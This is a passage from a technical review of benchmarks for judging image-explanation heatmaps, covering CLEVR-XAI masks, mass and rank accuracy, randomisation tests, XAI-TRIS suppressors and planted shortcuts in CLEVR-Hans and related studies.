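Even Unique can include an object that isn't needed for the answer. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for an image with two cubes, both brown. The question isn't degenerate, because the cylinder is needed to tell which cube it means, but looking at either cube gives the correct answer. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that still gives the right answer the "effective question", which here is "What color is the cube?" In their tests on questions about attributes, the length of the full program had no clear effect on accuracy, but every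 system made more errors as the effective question got longer. This would be expected if the systems often skipped steps they didn't need. A faithful heatmap of a system that skipped the cylinder would leave the cylinder out, and would score lower under Unique as a result.

### Absence, counting and comparison

When the answer is "no", there is no matching object to mark. In the example scene, Unique First-non-empty marks the anchor and the three objects to its left, which someone would have to check and reject. But someone could just as reasonably look for blue objects first, find the blue cube, and see that it is on the wrong side, which would justify marking D and E instead. For 214 of the complex questions, no step after *scene* returns any object, so neither Unique First-non-empty nor Union exists.

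*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different convention. The benchmark, which consists mostly of photographs and other existing images, asks a model to answer a question and mark the visual evidence for its answer. People checked the reference masks. For 314 of the 1,157 questions, there is no valid evidence, usually because the object in the question is absent. The correct mask is then empty, and marking any region scores zero. But an empty mask does not prove that the model detected the absence. On these questions, 21.8 percent of the models' responses combined an empty mask with a wrong answer, and only 14.7 percent got both right.

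This convention works for models that can mark nothing, but most heatmap methods assign some relevance in every image, so they would all score zero.

Part of the problem is that the evidence is not in the image. *What is Missing?* (2026) discusses this for classifiers with units that respond to the absence of a concept. If the absence of stripes counts towards a class, images of that class usually have no stripes for a heatmap to highlight. The paper therefore computes heatmaps for the same class on images of other classes, where stripes may receive negative relevance. It warns that this does not prove that the model uses the absence, since heatmaps can be noisy. For a CLEVR question, the equivalent would be to add a blue object to the left of the ball and check whether it receives negative relevance for the answer "no".

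A mask can omit the objects that a counting question asks about. "How many small objects are left of the big purple metal ball?" has only one *unique* step, which finds the ball, so the Unique mask contains only the ball. The Unique First-non-empty mask adds the two small objects. VISTAQA also requires the counted objects, with a separate mask for each, and lowers the score for every missing or extra one.

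It is less clear whether the large green cube, which is also left of the ball, belongs in the mask. Deleting it leaves the answer at two, but shrinking it changes the answer to three, so its relevance depends on the intervention. A model that counts correctly has to determine that the cube is not small, and a faithful heatmap might well show this. Belsare and colleagues nevertheless claim that the targets and anchors are the unique correct explanation for their questions.

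Comparing two groups adds another difficulty, because objects can count for or against the answer. In the example scene, the answer to "Are there more metal objects than cubes?" is "yes", because there are three metal objects (B, C and D) and two cubes (B and E). The program has no *unique* step, so there is no Unique mask, as for about 10,000 of the complex questions. Unique First-non-empty marks B, C, D and E alike, although they affect the answer differently. C and D count towards "yes", and E counts towards "no". B is in both groups, so removing it lowers both counts by one and leaves the difference the same.

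Masks of whole objects also exclude the shadows and the floor. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use an object's shadow to work out its shape, in which case a faithful heatmap would put relevance outside the mask. They kept the shadows to make the scenes realistic. They consider questions about colour the safest, since an object's colour can only be found on the object itself. The bare floor is a more serious problem for relational questions. A count also depends on the absence of further matching objects, so the empty floor to the left of the ball, which no object mask can include, is part of the reason for the answer "two".

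When Arras and colleagues evaluated heatmaps on the complex questions, they left out every question that involves counting, including comparisons of two counts, because their network answered these less accurately. Its accuracy was between 72.2 and 93.0 percent on the various types of counting question and between 94.2 and 98.3 percent on the other types. Counting questions make up about a third of the complex set. They also left out existence questions with the answer "no", which they considered ambiguous because no object matches. The published scores for complex questions therefore don't measure how well heatmaps explain counting or the absence of an object.

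### Numbers instead of a mask

A mask says that an object matters but not how much. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, criticise CLEVR-XAI for this and propose images whose label is a known mathematical function of the shapes in them. In its simplest form, the label is a weighted sum,

F(I) = w₁g₁(I) + w₂g₂(I) + w₃g₃(I),

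where gᵢ(I) is the number of shapes of type i in image I, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and they serve as the ground truth for how important each type of shape is. The AIXI-Shape dataset uses circles, squares and crosses, with at most two of each per image. AIXI-Color uses circles in three intensities. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images.

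Suppose an image contains two circles and one square, and rescaling divides each count by two. The label is then 0.55 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.685. Each circle contributes 0.275 and the square contributes 0.135, so the heatmap should give each circle about twice as much relevance as the square. A heatmap with the opposite proportions would score equally well against a mask.

The ground truth is less clear when the function is not linear. In another version, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replace each gᵢ with sin(πgᵢ/2) and keep the same weights. One circle then adds 0.55 × sin(π/4) ≈ 0.39 to the label, and a second adds only about 0.16. If an image has two circles, removing either one lowers the label by about 0.16, but removing both lowers it by 0.55. The weight of 0.55 is the circles' combined contribution, and it does not determine each circle's share. Dividing it among pixels raises the same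 issue, because equal relevance per pixel gives a large circle more in total than a small one, although both add equally to the label.

To check the weights, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared them with explanations from LIME, a method that hides different combinations of an image's parts and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. With at most six shapes per image, there are at most 64 combinations, so they could test every one. They measured the distance between two maps by how much relevance would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other, with 0 for identical maps. For the linear label on AIXI-Shape, the distance was 0.047 when LIME explained the formula itself and 0.073 when it explained a network trained to predict the label. With the smallest number of combinations, it was 0.872. The agreement is good but expected, because LIME was fitting a weighted sum to a weighted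 sum. The check also relies on an explanation method to validate a ground truth meant for testing such methods.

A third version turns the sum into a yes-or-no label, which is 1 if g₁ − 0.5g₂ ≥ 0. With at most two shapes of each type, the label is 0 only if the first type is absent and the second is present, so a network could learn it perfectly without comparing the two counts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the label as showing whether there are more shapes of the first type than of the second, but one circle and two squares give 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the label is 1.

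A signed ground truth can express whether each object counts for or against an answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a dataset by Mamalakis and colleagues that labels each image by whether circles or squares cover more of it. Circles should have positive relevance for the answer "circles", and squares should have negative relevance. CLEVR-XAI cannot check these signs because it converts every heatmap to positive values before comparing it with the mask.

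Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, later put the AIXI shapes on textured backgrounds. One dataset has regular stripes, one has the same wood texture in every image, and one draws on 5,640 textures. They used these datasets to compare 13 heatmap methods. Methods that pass the output back through the network, such as LRP and Integrated Gradients, produced noisier maps but matched the ground truth better than Grad-CAM and its relatives or methods that hide parts of the image. However, the ground truth still assigns relevance to shapes or pixels, and the label depends only on how many shapes of each type there are, so moving a circle from left to right changes where the relevance should fall but not the reason for the answer.

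### Written explanations from the scene graph

A sentence can state a relation directly. In *CLEVR-X*, Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) added 3.6 million written explanations to about 850,000 CLEVR questions. They ran each question's program on the scene graph, recorded the objects each step returned, removed attributes irrelevant to the question, and put the rest into sentence templates. For a question about how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball, the explanation is that there is a cyan cylinder on the ball's right side. Unlike a mask of the two objects, this explanation would be wrong if the cylinder were on the left.

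Written explanations can also handle some of the cases that are difficult for masks. If nothing matches, the explanation is a sentence such as "There is no red cube." For a count, it lists all the matching objects and groups identical ones, as in "two red cubes". To keep the sentences readable, Salewski and colleagues leave out objects that an earlier step returned and a later one rejected. In the example scene, an explanation of how many small objects are left of the ball would mention the small cylinder and the small ball but not the green cube. The Union mask includes such rejected objects, and both choices are conventions. Written explanations also leave out which pixels the answer depends on and whether one object mattered more than another.

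To test whether people could recognise a complete explanation, Salewski and colleagues showed participants a question, an image and two explanations, one of which lacked at least one necessary object. Participants chose the complete one 92 percent of the time overall, but only 77 percent when the question compared two counts. The explanations are therefore mostly understandable, though people find it harder to judge which objects an explanation of a comparison should include.

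They also trained two existing models, PJ-X and FM, to answer the questions and write explanations. They scored the explanations with METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the reference sentences, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly. PJ-X scored 63.3 when the answer was an attribute, 57.3 when it was a number and 55.6 when it was yes or no. Overall, PJ-X scored higher than FM (58.9 against 52.5) but answered fewer questions correctly (63.0 percent against 80.3 percent). Since both models were trained to write these sentences, a close match shows that a model can describe the relevant objects in the expected way, but not that it used those objects to reach its answer.

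## Scoring heatmaps and the results on CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues proposed two scores for CLEVR-XAI, relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy, to measure how well a heatmap fits a mask. They intended both to replace intersection over union (IoU) because it is biased towards heatmaps that cover the whole object.

### Pooling the colour channels

A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most methods give each value its own relevance, which may be negative, so the tester has to pool the three relevances into one non-negative value before scoring. Suppose a pixel's relevances are 3, −1 and 0. Adding them gives 2, taking the largest absolute value gives 3, and adding their squares gives 10. Arras and colleagues tried ten such rules and kept the best one for each method and score.

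The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose an object covers 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, and a heatmap gives each object pixel a relevance of 10 and each background pixel a relevance of 1. The object then has 10,000 of the 25,384 units of relevance, or 39 percent. Squaring the values raises its share to 87 percent (100,000 of 115,384) without changing the ranking of the pixels. Arras and colleagues got their best mass scores with sums of squares. For the plain gradient, the best variant squared the gradient once before pooling and again during it, so the published mass score was computed from the gradient's fourth power.

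### Three scores and their biases

Let Rₚ be the pooled relevance of pixel p, G the ground-truth mask, K the number of pixels in G, and N the number of pixels in the image.

Mass accuracy = (sum of Rₚ over the pixels in G) / (sum of Rₚ over all N pixels)

Rank accuracy = |T ∩ G| / K, where T is the set of the K pixels with the highest relevance

IoU = |B ∩ G| / |B ∪ G|, where B is the set of pixels whose relevance is at least some threshold t

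All three metrics range from 0 to 1, but they can differ sharply for the same heatmap. If a map spreads all its relevance evenly over 200 pixels of a 1,000-pixel object, its mass accuracy is 1 and its IoU is 0.2. Its rank accuracy is about 0.24, because the other 800 places in T go to pixels with zero relevance, few of which happen to lie on the object. If a map instead gives every pixel of that object a relevance of 1 and one background pixel a relevance of 1,000, its mass accuracy is 0.5 but its rank accuracy is 0.999.

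IoU also depends on the threshold t. If the tester sets t so that B has exactly K pixels, then IoU = r/(2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy, so the two scores contain the same information. For example, a rank accuracy of 0.72 corresponds to an IoU of 0.56. Researchers still use rank accuracy, including with masks that experts have drawn by hand. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) pairs it with a score that checks the positions of positive and negative relevance separately, a check that pooling makes impossible.

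A score is hard to interpret without its chance level. A uniform heatmap gives every pixel the same relevance, so its mass accuracy is K/N. A random ranking of the pixels has the same expected rank accuracy. For a 1,000-pixel mask on a 128-by-128 image, this chance level is 1,000/16,384 = 0.061. At that resolution, the average CLEVR-XAI mask covers 428 pixels for Single Object, 837 for Unique and about 2,650 for All Objects, so the chance levels are about 0.03, 0.05 and 0.16.

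Enlarging the mask can never lower mass accuracy, because adding a pixel q to G adds R_q ≥ 0 to the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. A researcher who is unsure which objects belong in the mask can therefore raise this score, but not lower it, by including more of them. Rank accuracy can fall, because K grows with the mask and more of the map's top-ranked pixels must then lie inside the mask to keep the same score. On the simple questions, the mass accuracy of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, rose from 0.60 with the Single Object mask to 0.73 with All Objects, while its rank accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.34. To correct for mask size, *xaitimesynth* (2026), a package for testing explanations of time series, can normalise its ranking scores for the share of the input inside the mask.

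### Why a mask score cannot test "left of"

In an image with a red square A on the left and a blue circle B on the right, the answer to "Is A left of B?" is yes and the answer to "Is B left of A?" is no. Both questions are about the same two objects, so they have the same mask, which contains the pixels of A and B. A heatmap that covers A and B evenly, and nothing else, has a mass accuracy, a rank accuracy and an IoU of 1 for both questions. It would also score perfectly for "Are A and B the same colour?" The heatmap could come from a method that ignores the word "left", or it could be a faithful explanation of a network that only checks whether both objects are present.

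A mask can test a relation indirectly if the relation decides which object is the target. In the earlier scene with six objects, the Unique mask for the question about the large object left of the ball contains the ball and the green cube. Changing "left" to "right" replaces the green cube with the blue one, so a heatmap that marks the green cube both times loses points on the second question. But a heatmap that marks only the ball has a mass accuracy of 1 on both questions, since the ball is in both masks. Only rank accuracy or IoU would reveal the missing cube. Even a heatmap that marks the correct cube each time doesn't show how the network found it.

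### The CLEVR-XAI comparison

In 2020, Arras and colleagues compared explanation methods on a Relation Network, a 2017 design that was then among the best on CLEVR. Four convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid of features. The network pairs the grid's cells with one another, attaches a summary of the question to each pair, processes every pair identically, and adds up the results to choose one of 28 possible answers. It correctly answered 93.3 percent of the CLEVR test questions and 98.2 percent of the simple CLEVR-XAI questions.

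The table gives the mean scores for questions that the network answered correctly. The complex questions exclude counting and existence questions with the answer "no". Four of the methods are variants of others. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients that SmoothGrad averages, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. Deconvnet is an older method similar to Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

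| Method | Simple, Single Object (mass) | Simple, Single Object (rank) | Complex, Unique (mass) | Complex, All Objects (mass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
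| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Uniform heatmap (chance) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The Single Object scores are the most informative, because a high score requires a heatmap concentrated on one object out of several. Scenes have three to ten objects, so a map that covered them all evenly, regardless of the question, would score roughly 0.18. LRP's 0.85 and Integrated Gradients' 0.71 are far above that, so their maps must depend on the question.

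Grad-CAM scores low partly because of its low resolution. With the layer sizes that Arras and colleagues report, the last convolutional grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so one cell covers about 330 pixels, whereas a small object covers 189 on average. For target objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy rose to 0.29 and its rank accuracy to 0.55. A more important weakness for relations is that Grad-CAM gives each feature a single weight for the whole image, so two places with the same features receive the same relevance. If identical cubes stand on both sides of the ball, and their surroundings look alike, Grad-CAM cannot assign more relevance to the one on the left.

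LRP's scores increased with the network's confidence, and its mass accuracy was 0.90 for answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999. Arras and colleagues suggest that when the network is less confident, it uses several objects, so the relevance spreads across them. They also repeated the test with only colour questions, which they consider the safest, and the scores of the best methods barely changed. They take this as evidence that the network relies mainly on the target for every type of question. The argument is somewhat circular, because the evidence for what the network relies on comes from heatmaps.

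Two of the network's mistakes provide more convincing evidence, though each is only a single case. The network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball. All the heatmaps missed the ball, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had looked at a small brown cylinder. The network also answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a small shiny red ball, but here LRP put 88 percent of its relevance on the ball, which suggests that the network found the right object and misjudged its colour. In both cases the heatmap points to a specific cause of the error, which it could not do if the method simply marked the object in the question.

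### Tuning and its effect on the scores

Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark itself. For each one, they tried different variants, settings and pooling rules, and reported the score of the combination that did best on the Single Object measure. Machine learning researchers customarily tune on separate data, but here there was no separate set of questions for tuning. The chosen settings were, however, used unchanged on the complex questions. The scores therefore show each method at its best. Someone explaining a network on photographs has no masks to tune with and may get much worse results.

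The score of Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the baseline. On the simple questions, its mass accuracy was 0.27 with a black baseline, the default in the original method, and 0.71 with a baseline of the dataset's average colour. That colour is grey, like the floor in CLEVR scenes. Because the method multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, the floor then gets almost no relevance, whatever the network computed. The score of 0.97 with the All Objects mask is therefore at least partly due to the baseline. Arras and colleagues similarly expect that Gradient × Input would have scored higher if they had shifted the pixel values so that grey became zero.

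Other methods were also sensitive to their settings. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and been little better than the plain gradient with the amount of noise and number of samples its inventors recommend. LRP has several rules for passing relevance down through a layer. The best combination used the α₁β₀ rule, which includes only positive contributions, in every hidden layer. Arras and colleagues got very poor results when they used the ε rule, which also includes negative contributions, in every layer.

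Wojciech Samek, one of the study's three authors, also co-invented LRP. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a team that knows one method especially well may find better settings for it than for its competitors. A replication by people with no stake in LRP would be stronger evidence, and the dataset and code needed for one are public.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

The ranking is nearly the reverse of Adebayo and colleagues' results with randomised weights, where plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit for a network that had learned nothing about digits. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail such tests cannot support tasks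 that require explanations faithful to the model.

Arras and colleagues reply that the randomised network is not the one people want to explain. They make the same objection to the remove-and-retrain test, in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation had done no better than chance. Their own test leaves the network and the images unchanged.

Part of the conflict arises because the two tests measure different things. The randomisation test checks whether a map depends on the model's weights, but a map that does can still mark the wrong place, so Grad-CAM can pass this test and fail CLEVR-XAI. The tests also treat signs differently. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the maps from Integrated Gradients kept their visible structure, but the signs of the relevances became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. CLEVR-XAI scores cannot reflect this change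 because pooling removes the signs.

Guided Backpropagation is the harder case, because one side finds it unfit for explaining a model and the other finds that it locates the relevant object well. Binder and colleagues, who include Samek and other inventors of LRP, blame the measure of similarity. The randomisation test often compares maps A and B with a structural similarity index, which contains the factor

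(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For noisy maps the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor, which is why noise passes so easily. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which would explain their good results. Binder and colleagues add that randomising a layer sometimes hardly changes the network. In a ResNet, a common design in which shortcuts carry signals past each layer, they found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar as well.

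Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random network both respond to it, and correct maps for the two look the same. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which the correct map for a trained network differs from the map a random network would give.

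In one task, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition, each to 99 percent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. The trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both photographs. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld judged these example maps by eye, but the evidence fits the CLEVR-XAI results, because CLEVR scenes also contain objects that the network has to ignore. They still accept that an explanation must depend on the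 model, but conclude that even careful randomisation tests may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

A mathematical objection to LRP and Guided Backpropagation is harder to dismiss. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) concerns methods that multiply relevance by one matrix per layer on the way back to the pixels. If the matrices have no negative entries, their product tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting point into the same pattern. In a toy example with two neurons per layer, each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the split is 67 to 33 after one layer, 52 to 48 after three and about 50 to 50 after five. Starting from the right neuron gives almost the same result after five layers. A heatmap from a deep network would then hardly depend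 on which answer it is meant to explain.

Arras and colleagues respond that they saw no such effect in their 12-layer network, where the maps followed the target object. But their evidence doesn't fully answer the objection. In LRP, the matrices depend on the neurons' activations, which in a Relation Network change with the question. The map could therefore move from one object to another when the question changes and still be the same for the answers "metal" and "rubber". Testing this would require heatmaps for different answers to the same question about the same image, but Arras and colleagues always explained the answer the network gave.

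Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation for both sides' findings. They show that Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP both discard negative terms during the backward pass. For a random network with one large hidden layer, they prove that the resulting map is approximately the input image. The active hidden neurons are those whose weight vectors point roughly in the image's direction. Adding these vectors with only positive factors gives a vector close to the image, whereas an ordinary gradient also subtracts some of them, which destroys the resemblance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps represent the input information that reaches the decision, rather than how much each pixel contributed. This would explain why the maps look sharp, do well in deletion tests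 and barely change when the weights are randomized.

If Zheng and colleagues are right, a good CLEVR-XAI score shows that a method can trace which object's information reaches the answer, but not that its relevance values measure how much each object contributes. Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.58 on single objects does rule out the simplest criticism, that its maps only detect edges, because an edge detector cannot respond to the question.

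Researchers still use the randomisation test but now expect less of it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one repair that averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise and another that drops the biased similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic and cites Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient. Calling it necessary is too strong if passing means that a map must change greatly, because some randomised networks behave much like the original, as Binder and colleagues point out.

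### XAI-TRIS and suppressor variables

Arras and colleagues did not score an edge detector or any other map made without using the network. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, compared sixteen explanation methods with four such baselines: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random noise, and the image itself. They mostly kept each method's default settings.

Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from the game Tetris. Only the T and L shapes occur. Clark and colleagues combined them with the background in four ways, with 40,000 images for each dataset:

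- In the linear task, a T near the top left corner means one class and an L near the bottom right corner means the other.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes have the same positions, but the generator multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the two.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes differ from the background in the same direction.

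XOR is a relational task because its label depends on whether two things are the same. Each shape is light in half of the images in each class, so neither shape alone gives any information about the label. The mask is open to the same objection as the mask for "A left of B". It contains both shapes in every image, so a heatmap that covers the T and the L scores perfectly whether or not they match.

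Clark and colleagues used three backgrounds: independent random noise in each pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. The smoothed noise creates suppressor variables. These carry no information about the label by themselves, but a model can use them to cancel noise in variables that do.

Two pixels are enough for an example. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let n be random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The pixel values are

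x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n.

The sign of x₁ alone predicts the label correctly in about 69 percent of cases. The pixel x₂ alone is useless, because it contains only noise. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient gives both pixels relevance of the same size. In photographs, a patch of background can help in the same way as x₂ if it shows how bright the light is, because a network can use it to correct for the lighting on the object.

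Whether x₂ belongs in a correct explanation depends on what the explanation is for. The model uses x₂, and setting it to zero lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 percent, so a faithful heatmap should mark it. Clark and colleagues count it as a false positive because they regard a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or if the generator built in such an association. Their reason is that users often expect a heatmap to show what is truly related to the outcome. A doctor who sees relevance on healthy tissue, for example, may draw the wrong conclusion about the disease.

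This definition is harder to apply to relational tasks. In XOR, a single pixel of the T has no more statistical association with the label than x₂ does, and it becomes informative only in combination with the L. It counts as important because the generator was designed to place it there. A rule that excluded every feature without an association of its own would exclude both shapes.

Clark and colleagues used three scores, two of which are the same as rank accuracy and mass accuracy. The third is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far relevance has to move and which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used to compare maps. Clark and colleagues divide this distance by the longest possible one, the image's diagonal, and subtract the result from 1. This score penalizes misplaced relevance only mildly. A perfect copy of the mask, shifted by 32 pixels so that it misses the shape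 entirely, has a mass accuracy of 0 but scores 0.64.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and required a test accuracy of about 80 percent or more. No explanation method was best in every case. Scores were mostly lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as they had predicted from the effect of suppressors. Scores also depended on the network, even when the networks were about equally accurate. Explanations of the convolutional network were better in the rigid task, while those of the fully connected network were relatively better in the multiplicative and XOR tasks.

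On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge detector beat nearly all the explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. This is a poor result for the methods, but the images favour edge detection. Smoothed noise has no sharp edges, so nearly all the edges in an image belong to the shapes, and the mask includes every shape. In the rigid task, Clark and colleagues also had to make the shapes stand out strongly before the networks could learn them, and they advise caution about those scores. A task with a distractor shape that the mask left out would be much harder for an edge detector.

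How researchers use a benchmark can remove such a safeguard. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) tested heatmap methods on XAI-TRIS and CLEVR-XAI with a ResNet-18, which takes an image but no question. Without the question, the same CLEVR image could have different labels, and accuracy was only about 58 percent. The study therefore kept only scenes where at least 60 percent of the objects share a material, used that material as the label, and scored the heatmaps with the All Objects mask. Accuracy rose to about 91.5 percent, but a heatmap could now score well without singling out particular objects. One of the methods uses gradients averaged over the training set, and another also uses the gradient for the individual image. The second did better on the linear XAI-TRIS task (0.314 against 0.235), but the first did better on CLEVR-XAI. The paper attributes the CLEVR-XAI result to objects of the dominant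 material tending to occupy similar regions across the training images.

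## Testing whether an explanation reveals a shortcut

A good mask score is evidence for an explanation method only if the network used the objects in the mask. Researchers can avoid this assumption by planting a shortcut. They generate training images in which an irrelevant feature always accompanies the correct answer, check that the network depends on that feature, and see whether the explanation reveals it.

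### CLEVR-Hans

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) planted shortcuts in CLEVR scenes. They named their dataset CLEVR-Hans after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. Images in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but its colour is random in the test images. Images in the second class contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images, but it can also be rubber in the test images. The third class has no planted shortcut. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four with shortcuts, and some of its rules involve position. For example, images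 in one class contain a cyan object in front of two red ones, and the cyan object is always a small cube in the training and validation images.

A network that had learned only the intended rules would do about equally well on the validation and test images. Stammer and colleagues trained a ResNet on CLEVR-Hans3, and its accuracy fell from 99.55 percent on the validation images to 70.34 percent on the test images. On CLEVR-Hans7, accuracy fell from 96.09 to 84.50 percent. The grey cube caused most of the drop on CLEVR-Hans3 and the metal sphere seemed to cause none, so the network had apparently learned only the first of these two planted shortcuts.

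A heatmap cannot reveal the grey shortcut, because the cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A map that marks the cube is equally correct for a network that detects large cubes and one that detects grey cubes. Stammer and colleagues also trained a ResNet with an extra penalty that pushed its Grad-CAM maps towards the outlines of the relevant objects. The maps then showed clearly which objects mattered, but the network continued to rely on the shortcut, and test accuracy was still only 70.77 percent.

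To separate colour from shape, Stammer and colleagues built another model that first turns the image into a table of objects, with entries for shape, size, colour, material and position, and then classifies the table. Integrated Gradients can score the relevance of each entry, such as "grey" or "cube", separately. This model also used the shortcut, and its explanations showed this. Its accuracy was 98.55 percent on validation images but 81.71 percent on test images. When the researchers penalised any use of the entry "grey", test accuracy on the first class rose from 52.98 to 83.50 percent, which is good evidence that the explanations were right.

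Some studies use CLEVR-Hans without testing whether an explanation reveals a shortcut. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) compared a self-explaining classifier with Grad-CAM and LIME on CLEVR-Hans7 and another dataset. Participants rated the classifier's explanations as more intuitive and trustworthy, but such ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used CLEVR-Hans to test a system that infers logical rules from images, and reported accuracies of 88.37 percent on validation images and 81.85 percent on test images. These figures measure how well the inferred rules classify images, and the gap between them suggests that some of the rules included a planted attribute.

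### Comparing a shortcut model with a clean one

A heatmap might mark a planted feature for any network, including one that ignores the feature. Researchers can check this by training two networks, one on data with the shortcut and one on data without it, and comparing the explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The three signals they planted were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned a signal, they added the signal to images the network had put in some other class and measured how often its answer changed to the signal's class. They called a network a spurious model if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and a normal model if it happened less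 than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class.

This check is necessary because networks do not always learn the shortcuts that researchers plant. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five kinds of target sound with background sounds. The trained models relied on the background in four cases. In the fifth, which paired dogs with a clock, there was no evidence that they used the sound of the clock to recognise dogs.

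Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps could locate the tag and the stripes if the tester knew about the signal and chose images that contained it. The blurred background was harder to detect. Heatmaps could also wrongly suggest that a normal model used the signal. On images without the signal, heatmaps did not conclusively show that the model that relied on it was defective. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had not heard about possible signals. Among those who had, only a concept explanation helped, and only when the signal was visible.

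*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a 2025 study of training-data explanations, gives a simple example of why images without the signal are so difficult. A network learned to recognise sheep by a patch in the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM marked the sheep but could not mark the missing patch, which was the reason for the mistake.

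Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the way Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps. In a test with artificial explanations, similarity scores ranged from 0.965 to 0.996 for heatmaps of pure noise and from 0.990 to 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Comparing a single pair of networks also leaves open whether a difference comes from the shortcut or from the random start of training.

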